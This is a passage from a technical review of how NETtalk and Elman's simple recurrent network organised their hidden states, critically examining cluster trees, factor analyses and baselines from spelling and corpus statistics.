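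The consonants are harder to explain this way. The input code for the c in "cat" is closer to that for the c in "city" than to that for the k in "Ken", but the c in "cat" and the k in "Ken" have the same output code. If consonants group by sound, training must have moved them away from the arrangement that the input code alone would produce. This makes the lower part of the consonant branch better evidence of learning than the vowel–consonant split, even if the network partly learned Sejnowski and Rosenberg's own table of features.

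They acknowledged building in knowledge of this kind. The 1988 chapter describes the network as having considerable "innate" knowledge, in the form of the input and output codes they chose, but none specific to English. The 1987 paper has "without" where the chapter has "with", apparently a misprint, since the rest of the sentence doesn't follow from it.

### The Purdue reproduction

In *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*, Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz (1989) of Purdue University rebuilt the network to compare it with the way children learn to speak. They kept the 203 input units and 80 hidden units but used 32 output units, because Spanish has sounds that English lacks. They trained separate networks on 1,023 words from first-grade children, 1,008 words from English-speaking adults and 918 words from Spanish-speaking parents. After 25 passes, the network trained on the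 children's speech got 87% of the phonemes right. The Spanish network reached 94% after only 10 passes, helped by far more regular spelling and by transcriptions without speech errors.

Like Sejnowski and Rosenberg, Tenorio and colleagues clustered type averages using Euclidean-style distances between hidden states and complete linkage. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had paired each letter with its phoneme in the training words, but Tenorio and colleagues paired it with the phoneme the network produced, so a c that the network wrongly pronounced as /k/ counted towards the leaf for c and /k/. This makes the leaves tidier than grouping by the correct phoneme would, because the network's outputs are calculated from its hidden states.

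The companion volume of trees, *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development-Cluster Plots* (1990), covers five stages of training for each language, as well as networks that learned one language after the other. This makes the Purdue work more useful than a simple replication, because the input code and the clustering method alone can't explain a tree that changes during training.

On the children's speech, the final tree broadly matched the original. The vowel letters formed one large cluster separate from the consonants, and within it a, e, i and u had their own clusters. The consonants were less orderly, with some grouped by letter, such as the various pronunciations of t, and others by a mixture of letter and sound, such as m with n, or s with v and f.

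The Purdue network learned in a different order, however. NETtalk had separated vowels from consonants before it recognised word boundaries. After the first pass, the Purdue network got only word and sentence boundaries right, and after five passes these formed the most distinct clusters in the tree. Its vowels and consonants separated gradually, and the distance between the two most distinct clusters grew from 2.8 to 3.4 over the 25 passes.

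The network trained on Spanish separated vowels from consonants less directly. After two passes, u and y were among the consonants, and after four, i had joined them. By the sixth pass all the vowel letters were together, but their group also included the word and sentence boundaries. They formed their own cluster only at the tenth. Over the same period, the number of different letter-to-sound correspondences in the network's answers fell from 109 to 53, as it settled on one or two sounds for most letters. At least for Spanish, then, training produced the vowel–consonant split in the final tree.

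It is unresolved whether the network learned this structure from the spellings or from the output code, because the Purdue targets were articulatory too. There are signs that the code mattered. Tenorio and colleagues attributed the grouping of silent letters with word boundaries to their codes, which both switch on a unit called "elide". The consonant clusters in the Spanish tree also have names like voiceless alveolars, voiced velars and nasals, which are combinations of the features the team used to write the targets.

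The networks that learned two languages show that the letter-to-sound code doesn't determine the whole tree. After Tenorio and colleagues trained the Spanish network on the children's English for 25 passes, it had 105 correspondences, about as many as a network that had learned only English, but some of the correspondences were different and so was the hierarchy. Some of those for u and i were now clustered with m, n, t and d instead of with the vowels. The training words, targets and architecture were the same as for the English-only network. Only the starting weights differed, as in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's comparison, but here they came from earlier training instead of being small random numbers.

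That makes the agreement among the three original networks look more limited. Networks that started from different small random weights produced nearly the same tree, but a network whose starting weights already encoded Spanish produced a different one. This may be partly because the Spanish-trained network had not finished learning English. On adult speech, it got 81% of the English phonemes right after 25 passes, while a network that started fresh got 87%. Tenorio and colleagues suspected that the regular mapping of Spanish had left it in a poor solution that was hard to escape.

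## NETtalk retrained without articulatory features

Rosenberg retrained NETtalk for a conference paper in 1987, after the computer scientist Jerome Feldman suggested using a local code. With this code, the targets no longer contained any information about how a speaker forms each sound.

Any two of the new targets differ on exactly two units, so the target for /p/ is no closer to the target for /b/ than to the target for a vowel. The 48 phonemes that Rosenberg analysed, four others and three special symbols account for all 55 output units, which leaves none for stress and syllable boundaries. In the original targets, the stress and syllable-boundary units had contributed most to separating vowels from consonants.

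### Training and averaging

The new network kept the seven-letter window and the 80 hidden units. Rosenberg trained it on 16,000 words from the pocket dictionary. (He writes eleven thousand in one sentence, but also reports that ten passes came to 160,000 words.) After training, it got 92% of the phonemes and 56% of the whole words right on the training set, and 90% of the phonemes and 49% of the words right on 1,000 other dictionary words. The word scores are much lower because one wrong phoneme makes the whole word wrong. If errors fell independently on 10% of letters, a seven-letter word would be right 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The scores on old and new words are close enough that memorising individual words can't explain much of the performance.

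Rosenberg then switched learning off, ran the 1,000 new words through the network and recorded its hidden states. For each phoneme, he averaged the hidden states for the windows in which that phoneme was the right answer, leaving out those the network got wrong. Including them made no significant difference. This gave 48 averages of 80 numbers each.

He measured the similarity of two phonemes by the correlation r between their average activations across the 80 hidden units, and used 1 − r as the distance. Two phonemes that activate the same units in the same proportions are therefore close together, even if one activates them more strongly. He called his clustering method "centroid", but the method he defined is average linkage.

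Complete linkage gave similar results, but this alone is only mildly reassuring, because the same two linkages also agreed on a false split in the row of five points. The split that Rosenberg found has stronger support because it corresponds to a distinction that was not built into the clustering method or the output code, whereas the false split corresponded to nothing outside the data.

### Vowels by articulation, consonants by letter

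The tree again had two main branches. One contained only vowels, and the other contained the consonants and two exceptions, which Rosenberg lists as /*/ (the o in "one", which starts like a w) and /y/ (the y in "yet"). Both involve a glide, a sound that shares properties with vowels and consonants, so they do not seriously weaken the split. The paper's clearest result is that the split between vowels and consonants remained without the articulatory code.

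The vowel branch divided next into front vowels ("beat", "bit", "bet", "bake", "bat") and back vowels ("boot", "book", "father", "bought", "boat"). The central vowels ("but" and the first syllable of "about") then separated from the back group. Below that, Rosenberg found an ordering by tongue height. Among the front vowels, the high "beat" and "bit" separated from "bake" and "bat", with "bet" in between. Among the back vowels, "boat" and "father" separated from the high "boot" and "book".

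Rosenberg's labels for vowel height are a little loose. He calls the vowels of "bake" and "bat" low, but the original network's articulatory code classed the vowel of "bake" as medium, like that of "bet", and only that of "bat" as low. The clear similarity between "bake" and "bat" is that both vowels are spelled with an a. The vowel of "boat" isn't especially low either. English usually spells it with an o, as it does the vowel of "father" in words like "dot".

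Rosenberg describes the consonants as clustering around letters. The sounds at the start of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test" formed one group, and all of them can correspond to a t in English spelling (the "sh" sound does in "nation"). The two sounds of x, in "excess" and "examine", formed another. The hard and soft sounds of g went together. So did /p/ and /f/, presumably because of words with ph, although in the articulatory code /p/ had differed from /b/ on only one unit.

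The original tree had grouped the consonants more by sound than by letter, so the change suggests that the articulatory targets had supplied the grouping by sound. It doesn't prove this, because Rosenberg also changed the leaves, the distance measure, the linkage and the training words. The leaves of the original tree were letter-to-sound correspondences, so the c of "cat" and the k of "Ken" were separate leaves and could end up side by side. In the new tree both belong to the single leaf for /k/, so that kind of grouping can't appear. Clustering the new network's 79 or so correspondences in the original way would have isolated the effect of the targets.

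### Three factors for ten vowels

To look at the vowels more closely, Rosenberg used factor analysis, a method for explaining many correlated variables with a few underlying ones, called factors. He analyzed ten vowels, leaving out diphthongs such as the vowel of "bite", in which the tongue moves during the sound. The vowels were his variables and the 80 hidden units were his observations, so each factor was a pattern of activity across the hidden units. A vowel's loading on a factor was the correlation between that pattern and the vowel's own pattern.

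The method finds principal components, then rotates them so they are easier to interpret. Suppose one vowel has loadings of 0.6 and 0.6 on two components, and another has 0.6 and −0.6. Turning both axes by 45 degrees gives the first vowel loadings of 0.85 and 0, and the second 0 and 0.85. Each vowel's squared loadings still add up to 0.72, so the rotated factors together explain as much as the components did. Each vowel now lies along one axis, which makes the axes easier to name. Rosenberg used the Varimax rotation, which keeps the axes perpendicular and makes the loadings, as far as possible, either large or near zero.

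Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance (23.0%, 22.4% and 22.4%). The vowels in "caught" (0.81), "father" (0.77) and "bat" (0.75) had the highest loadings on the first factor, which Rosenberg interpreted as lowness. The vowels in "boot" (0.91) and "book" (0.90) had the highest loadings on the second, which he called backness, and those in "beat" (0.81) and "bit" (0.79) had the highest on the third, which he called frontness.

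Frontness and backness are opposite ends of one dimension in the mouth, so a separate factor for each is odd. Varimax probably encourages this split, because it favors factors on which a few vowels have large loadings and the others have loadings near zero. Two of the ten vowels, those in "bun" and "bet", also lack a clear place in the solution. Neither has a loading above 0.52, and Rosenberg cites a rule of thumb that loadings below 0.55 are unreliable.

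Schwa, the unstressed vowel of "about", loaded at 0.68 on frontness although it is a central vowel, and Rosenberg calls this a bit of an anomaly. The tree, which he had drawn from the same correlations, grouped it with the back vowels. He says the two analyses match in outline, but they differ on individual vowels.

He then tested the interpretation with a regression, looking for the weighted sums of the three loadings that best predicted standard values for each vowel's place of articulation (how far forward or back the tongue is) and height. The predicted and actual values correlated at 0.96 for both place and height.

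### Which sounds the network confused

If the hidden states of two phonemes are close together, the network should confuse those phonemes more often. Rosenberg tabulated the network's guesses on the same 1,000 words, with a row for each correct phoneme and a column for each guessed phoneme, and correlated the rows with each other.

Most of the table had little structure because the network was usually right. Even if it guessed each of two phonemes correctly 90% of the time and otherwise mistook one for the other, the correlation between their rows would be only 0.20. The network consistently confused four pairs of consonants that sound alike but also share a spelling: the th sounds of "thin" and "this", the sounds of "gin" and "leisure", the n sounds of "net" and "button", and the two sounds of x.

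The vowels had more errors and formed three groups. One had the front vowels "beat", "bet" and "bit", one had "boot" and "book", and the third had non-high vowels such as "bat", "father" and "caught". A factor analysis of the confusions gave four factors, and the fits to the textbook values were 0.87 for place and 0.85 for height. Neither fit was statistically significant.

The confusions are evidence that the geometry of the hidden layer correlates with the network's behaviour, which a cluster tree can't establish. They don't show where that geometry comes from, because a network that had learned only which letters go with which sounds would also tend to confuse sounds spelled with the same letters.

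### Vowel spellings without a network

Rosenberg found an apparent map of the mouth in a network that had received no articulatory features. He then went back to the dictionary and calculated, for each of the ten vowels, the percentage of occurrences spelled with each letter.

| Vowel | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beat | 0.0 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| bit | 2.1 | 17.9 | 76.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
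| bet | 6.2 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| bat | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| father | 32.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| caught | 42.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| about (first vowel) | 24.8 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| boot | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
| book | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| bun | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 93.8 | 0.0 |

The counts depend on a convention in the dictionary. ibiblio's *NetTalk Corpus* explains that when several letters spell one sound, the compilers usually assigned the sound to the first letter, so the vowel of "beat" counts under the letter e. The network was trained on the same alignments, so the table describes the spelling system as it appeared in the training data.

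Vowels pronounced with similar mouth positions often share letters. The vowels in "boot" and "book" have almost identical rows in the table, as do those in "father" and "caught". Rosenberg applied the same factor analysis and regression to this table as to the hidden states. Four factors accounted for 89% of the variance. They predicted place of articulation with a fit of 0.95, almost as well as the hidden states had, and height with a fit of 0.79. He concluded that similar vowels have similar spellings in English, and that this regularity, which he had not seen described before, explained much of the structure in the hidden layer.

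Clustering the table leads to the same conclusion. Average linkage with Rosenberg's distance, 1 − r, first separates "beat", "bit" and "bet" from the other seven vowels, which then split into "boot", "book" and "bun" and a second group of "bat", "father", "caught" and "about". These are nearly the three groups that he found in the network's confusions. The main division also matches the one in the hidden-state tree, except that "bat", a front vowel, is grouped here with the back and central vowels instead of the other front vowels.

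There is reason to expect this agreement even before training. In the average of a phoneme's input windows, the values of the units for the middle letter are exactly the proportions in the table. For the vowel of "book", the average is 0.5 on the unit for o and 0.5 on the unit for u. Random weights roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so phonemes with similar spellings would tend to have similar averages in an untrained hidden layer too.

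This also removes the apparent contrast between the two branches of the tree, where vowels seemed to be grouped by articulation and consonants by letters. Grouping by shared letters would produce both results, because vowels that share letters tend to sound alike, while consonants that share letters often don't.

### Fits to ten points

All these correlations are based on ten vowels, and a regression with several predictors can fit ten points fairly well by chance. Soch (2025) proves in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* that if the predictors are unrelated to the outcome, a regression with n points and p fitted weights, including the constant, has an expected R² of (p − 1)/(n − 1). R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual values. With three factors and ten vowels, the expected R² is 3/9, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. The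 regressions on confusions and spellings used four factors, so their expected R² is 4/9.

R² can also be well above its average by chance. The formula in Soch (2025), *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis*, gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 in both cases. The table below compares Rosenberg's fits with these baselines, using R² and p values calculated from the F statistics he reported.

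| Source of the factors | Feature | r | R² | R² expected by chance | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Place | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.0008 |
| Hidden states | Height | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| Confusions | Place | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Confusions | Height | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Vowel spellings | Place | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.0075 |
| Vowel spellings | Height | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

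A correlation of 0.79 is less than one standard deviation above chance when four factors are fitted to ten points. The fit between spelling and place is real, but less significant than the p < 0.001 Rosenberg reported. The fits from the hidden states remain clearly significant. The ten vowels may amount to fewer than ten independent observations, because the vowels in "beat" and "bit" are articulated in similar positions, as are those in "boot" and "book". Even if each pair counted only once, an R² of 0.92 would still have a p value of about 0.01.

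Adjusting R² for the number of factors makes the comparison fairer. For place, the adjusted R² is 0.89 from the hidden states and 0.84 from the spellings, so the network could have added little. For height, the figures are 0.88 and 0.32.

### Vowel height and the neighbouring letters

Vowel height is therefore the best candidate for something the network contributed. Rosenberg suggested that this is because predicting height may take several letters. The letter o can spell the vowels of "dot", "bought", "book" and "boot", which are all back vowels but range from low to high. The letter e can spell the vowels of "bet" and "beat", which are both front vowels but differ in height. In such cases the letter nearly determines whether the vowel is front or back, but a reader needs the next letter to determine its height. The spelling table uses only the letter itself, while NETtalk's window also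 includes three letters on each side. If this explanation is right, Rosenberg added, a network with a one-letter window should have trouble learning vowel height.

The difference between 0.88 and 0.32 is less certain than it looks. One fit is significant and the other isn't, but that doesn't test whether the two fits differ, and the difference is hard to estimate precisely with only ten vowels. The factor analysis of the spellings also discarded 11% of the variance, which could have contained some information about vowel height.

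A bigger problem is that the network's access to neighbouring letters doesn't show that it learned to use them for height. Because the neighbours are part of the input, they affect the averages even in an untrained network. A second o often follows the letter for the vowel of "boot" and rarely follows the letter for the vowel of "dot", so the average inputs for these two vowels already differ. A stricter baseline would extend the spelling table to all seven positions, giving each phoneme a row of 203 averages, and apply the same analysis to it. If this table predicted height as well as the hidden states do, learning would not be needed to explain the map.

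The same table would test the split between vowels and consonants, which the middle letter alone can't explain. The sounds /b/ and /k/ are on the same branch even though they are almost never spelled with the same letter. Their surroundings are similar, however, since consonants often have vowel letters next to them and vowels often have consonant letters. The average inputs may well split into much the same two branches, but Rosenberg's published numbers are not enough to check this.

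Researchers who look for phonetic structure in language models face the same difficulty. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) used principal component analysis to plot directions for vowels in Llama 3.2, a model trained on text. The layout partly matched phoneticians' chart of front and back vowels. McLaughlin and colleagues could read the phonemes of about 96% of words from the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at its input), compared with 42% for random embeddings. Random embeddings contain no information about spelling, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the vowel chart comes from shared letters.

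Exceptions to the spelling rules offer a way to separate spelling from sound. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, trained a classifier to tell from a word's embedding whether the word begins with a vowel sound. They trained it only on words whose first letter agrees with the sound, like "apple" and "banana", then tested it on words like "hour" and "university", where a classifier relying on the first letter would always be wrong. It got 41 of 41 right for one model, 39 of 41 for another and 49 of 50 for the third.

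NETtalk's dictionary has plenty of similar cases, such as the a in "many" and the u in "busy". Averaging over all the occurrences of a phoneme hides them, but individual hidden states would show them. Rosenberg mentions that he and Sejnowski had already clustered individual contexts for the letter c and had found regularities even among the irregular ones. A similar analysis of the vowels could test whether the a in "many" is closer to the vowel of "bit" than the a in "bat" is. The targets don't favor that arrangement, because the codes for the three sounds are equally far apart, and the shared letter tends to bring the two a's together.

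## Elman's tree of word categories

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) described a network that takes in one item at a time and retains information about earlier ones, whereas NETtalk received a fixed window of seven letters. Elman trained his network to predict the next word in simple sentences, then clustered its hidden states. The clusters separated nouns from verbs, people from animals, and food from breakable objects, although he had given each word an arbitrary code that carried no information about its meaning or grammar.

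### The simple recurrent network

Elman's main objection to an input window was that moving a pattern changes which input units it activates. A person sees 011100000 and 000111000 as the same pattern shifted by two places, but the two have only one active unit in common. A window also limits the length of the sequence, which is awkward for sentences.

A simple recurrent network has no window. Instead, it has an extra unit, called a context unit, for each hidden unit. After every input, the network copies the activity of each hidden unit to its context unit. At the next step, the context units feed the hidden layer along with the new input. The new hidden state is

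h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

where x_t is the current input, h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state, W and U hold the weights from the input units and the context units, b holds the biases, and f is an S-shaped function applied to each unit separately. The context units start at 0.5. The copying connections have a fixed weight of 1, and back-propagation adjusts all the other weights. Michael Jordan had described a similar network in 1986, but his fed back its output instead of its hidden state.

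Each hidden state depends on the one before it, so it can carry traces of inputs from several steps back, although they fade. Elman tested this memory with a long string of the syllables "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in random order. After 200 passes, a network with 20 hidden units predicted the vowels well, including how many would follow each consonant. Counting the vowels requires memory, because the second u of "guuu" looks the same as the third, but only the third comes before a consonant. The network could predict when a consonant would come next, but not which one. Elman's task with words was similar, since the exact word was usually unpredictable but the kind of word was not.

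### Random sentences from templates

Elman wrote a program that produced sentences of two or three words from 29 nouns and verbs. It filled each slot in templates such as human–eat–food with a random word of the right class, producing sentences like "woman smash plate" and "cat move". His table lists 16 templates and 12 classes, although the text mentions 15 and 13. Some verbs belonged to more than one class. "Break", for example, could fill the slot for destructive verbs or the one for verbs that can be used with or without an object.

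The program generated 10,000 sentences, and Elman joined them into one stream of 27,354 words with no markers between sentences. (The paper also gives the total as 27,454 and 27,534.) Each word had a local code that switched on one of 31 input units, two of which were spare. The network had 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units. It went through the stream six times, and its target at each step was the code for the next word.

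### Scoring predictions of random words

Even a perfect network would often be wrong on this task. After "woman eat", the next word could be "sandwich", "cookie" or "bread" with equal probability, so the best output is one third on each of the units for those three words. That output is a distance of 0.82 from the target, whichever word comes next. A network that has learned nothing about the sentences and switches all its output units off does only slightly worse, at 1.0. Elman's final error of 0.88, measured against the actual next words, is therefore hard to interpret.

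Elman instead compared the output with the probabilities of the possible next words. For each position in a sentence, he found all the sentences that were identical up to that point and counted how often each word came next. The average error against these probabilities was 0.053. He also calculated the cosine of the angle between the output and the list of probabilities. This cosine is 1 if the outputs are in the right proportions, whatever their overall size. The mean cosine was 0.916, which corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees.

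By this measure the network had learned fairly well which words can follow which. How much it relied on memory is less clear, because Elman reports no comparison with a network that lacked context units, and the current word alone is a strong clue to the next. Some predictions require memory. In the templates, people and small animals eat only food, whereas monsters, dragons and others in their class also eat people and small animals, so the right prediction after "eat" depends on the subject. Similarly, a verb follows "boy" at the start of a sentence, but a new sentence begins after "boy" at the end of one.

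The scores also come from the sentences Elman used for training. If the program chose templates evenly, the human–eat–food template came up about 600 times, and each of the 12 sentences it allows occurred about 50 times. Success on these sentences doesn't show how the network would handle a new one.

### The tree beside the templates

To examine the hidden states, Elman froze the weights, ran the whole stream through the network once more and saved the hidden state after every word. This gave 27,354 lists of 150 numbers. He averaged the lists for each of the 29 distinct words and clustered the averages. He didn't specify in the paper which linkage he used.

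One main branch contained the 11 verbs and the other contained the 18 nouns. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into people and animals. The animals divided into small (mouse, cat, dog) and large (monster, lion, dragon). The inanimate nouns divided into food, breakable things, and a group of three (car, book, rock) that could also be subjects, as in "rock move".

These six groups of nouns match the six noun classes in Elman's program. But the program had no class for animate things in general, so the split between animate and inanimate must come from something else, possibly from how often each class begins or ends a template.

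| Nouns grouped in the tree | Templates they begin | Templates they end |
|---|---|---|
| woman, girl, man, boy | 7 | 2 |
| mouse, cat, dog | 4 | 2 |
| monster, lion, dragon | 4 | 0 |
| car, book, rock | 1 | 3 |
| sandwich, cookie, bread | 0 | 3 |
| plate, glass | 0 | 2 |

Animate nouns mostly begin sentences and inanimate nouns mostly end them. The network has to use this difference to predict what comes next, because a verb follows a subject and a new sentence follows an object. The labels "usually a subject" and "usually an object" would therefore describe the two branches as well as "animate" and "inanimate" do, and the sentences give no reason to prefer either pair.

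In the printed templates, the large animals are distinctive because they never end a sentence. Elman says the network inferred their class from the fact that they always come before "chase", "break" and "smash". The templates don't quite support this, because people can also come before all three verbs, and the large animals come only before destructive verbs and "eat".

The verbs match the templates less neatly. Elman labels three groups, by whether the verb always, sometimes or never takes an object. "Think", "exist" and "sleep" never take one. In the printed templates, "move" and "break" belong to the class that sometimes does. But the leaves run in the order smell, move, see, think, exist, sleep, break, smash, like, chase, eat, and a branch is an unbroken run of leaves. Any branch that contains both "move" and "break" must therefore also contain "think", "exist" and "sleep".

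"Move" sits between "smell" and "see", which always take an object in the printed templates. All three can come before the same nouns, such as "rock" and "book". "Break" sits beside "smash", and both can come before "plate" and "glass". So the verbs may be grouped partly by which objects they take, not just by whether they need one. "Break" is like "move" in not needing an object and like "smash" in the objects it takes, but it can have only one place in a tree.

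### The invented word "zog"

Elman kept the weights frozen and replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", whose code the network had never received. He generated 10,000 new sentences, ran them through the network once and clustered the type averages again. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree, among "woman", "girl" and "boy". Elman suggested that people might use word order in the same way to guess what a new word means.

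"Man" and "woman" might be close together in the first tree because the network had learned similar input weights for them, or because similar words come before them. The experiment helps to separate these explanations, because the first explanation can't apply to "zog". Its code presumably used one of the spare input units, which had been off throughout training. Back-propagation changes an input weight in proportion to the input unit's activity, so the weights from a unit that is always off keep their starting values. Eight years later, Elman wrote in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* that the weights from an unused input tend towards zero. In either case, the network had learned nothing about "zog" itself, and any systematic information about its category had to come from U h_{t−1}, the contribution of the preceding words.

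Context alone can therefore put a word in the right category, although the network still had to learn the context weights and the codes for all the other words during training. But "man" could have appeared among the people in the first tree even if the network had learned nothing specific to that word.

### Plate's warning about averages

The computer scientist Tony Plate saw a more serious problem, which Elman reports in a footnote. A hidden state depends heavily on the inputs before it, and those inputs follow the rules for the current word's category. "Cookie" and "bread", for instance, both come after "eat" in every template where they appear. Averaging a word's hidden states over all its contexts does not remove the effects of those contexts, so words of the same category end up with similar averages.

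Plate warned that the categories in the tree could appear even without learning, as an artefact of averaging the hidden states before clustering them. He recommended clustering the individual tokens to check. If the tree was sound, every token should be closer to other tokens of the same word than to tokens of any other word.

### Clustering the tokens

Elman also clustered all the tokens. The tree was too large to print, but he reports that it would look the same as the tree of averages, except that each word's leaf would branch further into its occurrences. No token appeared in another word's branch.

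Elman printed the parts of the tree for some occurrences of "boy" and "girl". With some exceptions, occurrences at the start of a sentence formed one group and those at the end formed another. Those at the end grouped further by the words before them. Those at the start had no such order, since only an unrelated sentence came before them. The arrangement was similar for both words, and Elman concluded that two occurrences of "John" are related in the same way as the matching occurrences of "Mary". He thought the network could represent both the word and the particular occurrence without the index that a symbolic program might attach to each one.

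The tree of averages can't show any of this. However, the architecture guarantees much of the similarity between the two words. Suppose "boy" occurs after two different hidden states, g and h. The total inputs to the hidden units then differ by U(g − h), and the difference is the same if "girl" occurs after g and h instead. The S-shaped function distorts this parallel a little, but any simple recurrent network would show it, trained or not. Training can affect which contexts end up close together.

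The token tree meets the criterion Plate proposed, which is about words, but this only partly addresses his warning about categories. Each word has its own input unit, so every occurrence of "boy" receives the same contribution from the input weights. This draws the tokens of a word together even if the weights are random.

A rough calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the 150 hidden units have random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared distance between the total inputs from two different words is then 3.0 (150 × 0.1² × 2). The S-shaped function has a slope of at most 1/4, so the squared distance between the resulting hidden states is at most about 0.19. At the next step, those states become the context, and their difference adds about 0.28 (150 × 0.1² × 0.19) to the squared distance between total inputs, compared with 3.0 for a difference in the current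 word. The current word matters about ten times as much as the previous one, so tokens would group by word before any training.

Elman reports the same categories in the upper part of the token tree without averaging first. This seems to be a better answer to Plate's distrust of type averages, but the categories may still depend on those averages through the linkage method. Once the tokens of each word have merged into a group, the next merges depend on distances between groups. The mean squared distance between the tokens of two words equals the squared distance between their type averages plus the spread of each word's tokens around its own average. If Elman used average linkage on squared distances, these categories would therefore depend largely on the type averages. Single and complete linkage don't reduce to averages in this way.

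Elman could have answered Plate most directly by running the same sentences through the network with its starting weights, but he reports no such control. Kolen later found a surprising amount of clustering in recurrent networks with random weights, in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994).

Another option was to cluster the input weights. With a local code, W x_t is the list of 150 weights from the current word's input unit, so it contains no context. If those lists were similar for "boy" and "girl" but different for "cookie", averaging could not explain the similarity. It would have to come from training, since the codes were arbitrary and the starting weights presumably random.

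The distances in the token tree also don't match what matters for the output. To predict the next word, the network must distinguish "boy" as a subject from "boy" as an object, because that role determines whether a verb comes next. It doesn't have to distinguish "boy" from "girl", since they belong to the same class. Yet "boy" as a subject joins "boy" as an object before it joins "girl" as a subject. The larger distance between "boy" and "girl" reflects Elman's arbitrary input code.

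### Predicting "boy" where it had never occurred

In the 1998 paper, Elman gave two reasons for using local codes. They make the task harder because no two words resemble each other, and they let the activity of each output unit serve as an estimate of one word's probability. He also repeated the sentence experiment with codes that spread each word randomly over several units and got similar clusters, so the categories don't depend on giving each word its own unit.

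He then tested whether a network would treat a word like other members of its category in a position where the word had never appeared during training. The new grammar allowed 1,030 sentences, but some nouns were rare, so a random sample could easily omit them from some positions. Elman chose a sample of 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb, although other words for people were. After training, he gave the network the words "girl talks to" and looked at its predictions.

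After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network predicted words for other people much more strongly than "boy", in line with the sample. After 10,000 trials, it also predicted "boy" as an acceptable object. According to Elman, "boy" was otherwise used like the words for other people, for example as the subject of "eat", so the network gave it a similar hidden state and extended their uses to it.

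This is better evidence of a learned category than a cluster tree, because it comes from the network's output. The explanation is less secure. Elman supports it with a tree of the hidden states the network produced when it received each word, in which "boy" is close to other words for people. But predicting "boy" depends on the weights into its output unit, which don't affect those hidden states. The tree can show that the network treats "boy" like "girl" as an input, but the network might still treat them differently as outputs.

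The result also depended on how often the word occurred. If "boy" was common everywhere except as an object, the network was less likely to predict it there. Elman considers this an advantage, because some missing uses are ungrammatical. English speakers say "the ice disappeared" but not "she disappeared the ice", although "melted" works in both sentences.

### What Elman claimed for the categories

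Elman claimed that the network had found classes of words from word order alone, since the input codes contained no information about the classes. The classes were implicit regions in the space of hidden states, and no single unit or symbol stood for "noun". The boundaries of these regions could be sharp or soft. Nouns were far from verbs, but some smaller categories were less distinct.

Elman also claimed that the categories were hierarchical, with "dragon" among the large animals, the large animals among the animate nouns, and so on. The tree is weak evidence for this, because hierarchical clustering produces a hierarchy from any data. The templates give some reason to expect a hierarchy for the nouns, since all three animate classes can fill the position before "eat". A hierarchy suits the verbs less well, because "break" belongs to two classes.

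The network learned which words are used like "dragon" but had no information about what a dragon is, and Elman did not claim that it understood the words. He quoted the psychologist Jay McClelland, who compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Elman thought a more realistic model would also receive information about the world, and that word meanings would come from associating words with that information.

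He also cautioned against calling the hidden states representations of words in the usual sense, because they always reflect what came before. Elman (2009) extended this idea by proposing an account of people's word knowledge without a mental lexicon, the store of word entries that many linguists assume.

If word order alone can reveal the categories, it may be possible to find them without a network. In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) argued that trees like Elman's mainly describe the statistics of the training data and reveal little about the networks.

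## The same word categories computed from corpus statistics

Thornton based this argument on experiments at the University of Edinburgh. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment with sentences from his grammar. They then built a second tree directly from counts of which word followed which, and it looked much like the network's tree.

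### Repeating Elman's experiment

Chater and Conkey's network had 29 input units, one for each word, 150 hidden units and 150 context units. As in Elman's experiment, nothing marked the ends of sentences. They measured error against the next-word probabilities, as Elman had, and got 0.2, compared with his 0.05. They suggested that their local code might explain the higher error, because they understood Elman to have given each word a random string of bits. But Elman's published code also assigned one unit to each word, and only the choice of unit was random.

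The two errors may not be on the same scale. After "woman eat", three words are equally likely to come next, so an output of all zeros is a distance of 0.58 from the correct probabilities, or a root mean square error of 0.11 per unit over 29 units. If Chater and Conkey's 0.2 were also a figure per unit, their trained network would have done worse than one that always output zeros. Their 0.2 is therefore more likely to be the distance for the whole pattern.

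Elman's 0.053 can hardly be a distance of that kind, because he also reported an average angle of about 24 degrees between the outputs and the probabilities. In the three-word case, an output at that angle is at least 0.23 from the correct one. The figure makes more sense as an average over 31 units, which corresponds to a whole-pattern distance of about 0.30. If it is such an average, Chater and Conkey's network fitted the probabilities at least as well as Elman's.

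Their tree was still worse. When they averaged the hidden states for each current word, as Elman had, the tree separated nouns from verbs poorly and mixed up some classes of noun and verb.

### Three ways to average the hidden states

Chater and Conkey reasoned that the current word might be the wrong basis for averaging, since the hidden state also has to encode earlier words that help with prediction. They tried averaging by the next word instead, so that in "woman eat cookie" the hidden state after "woman" counts towards the average for "eat". They also tried averaging the change in the hidden state that each word causes.

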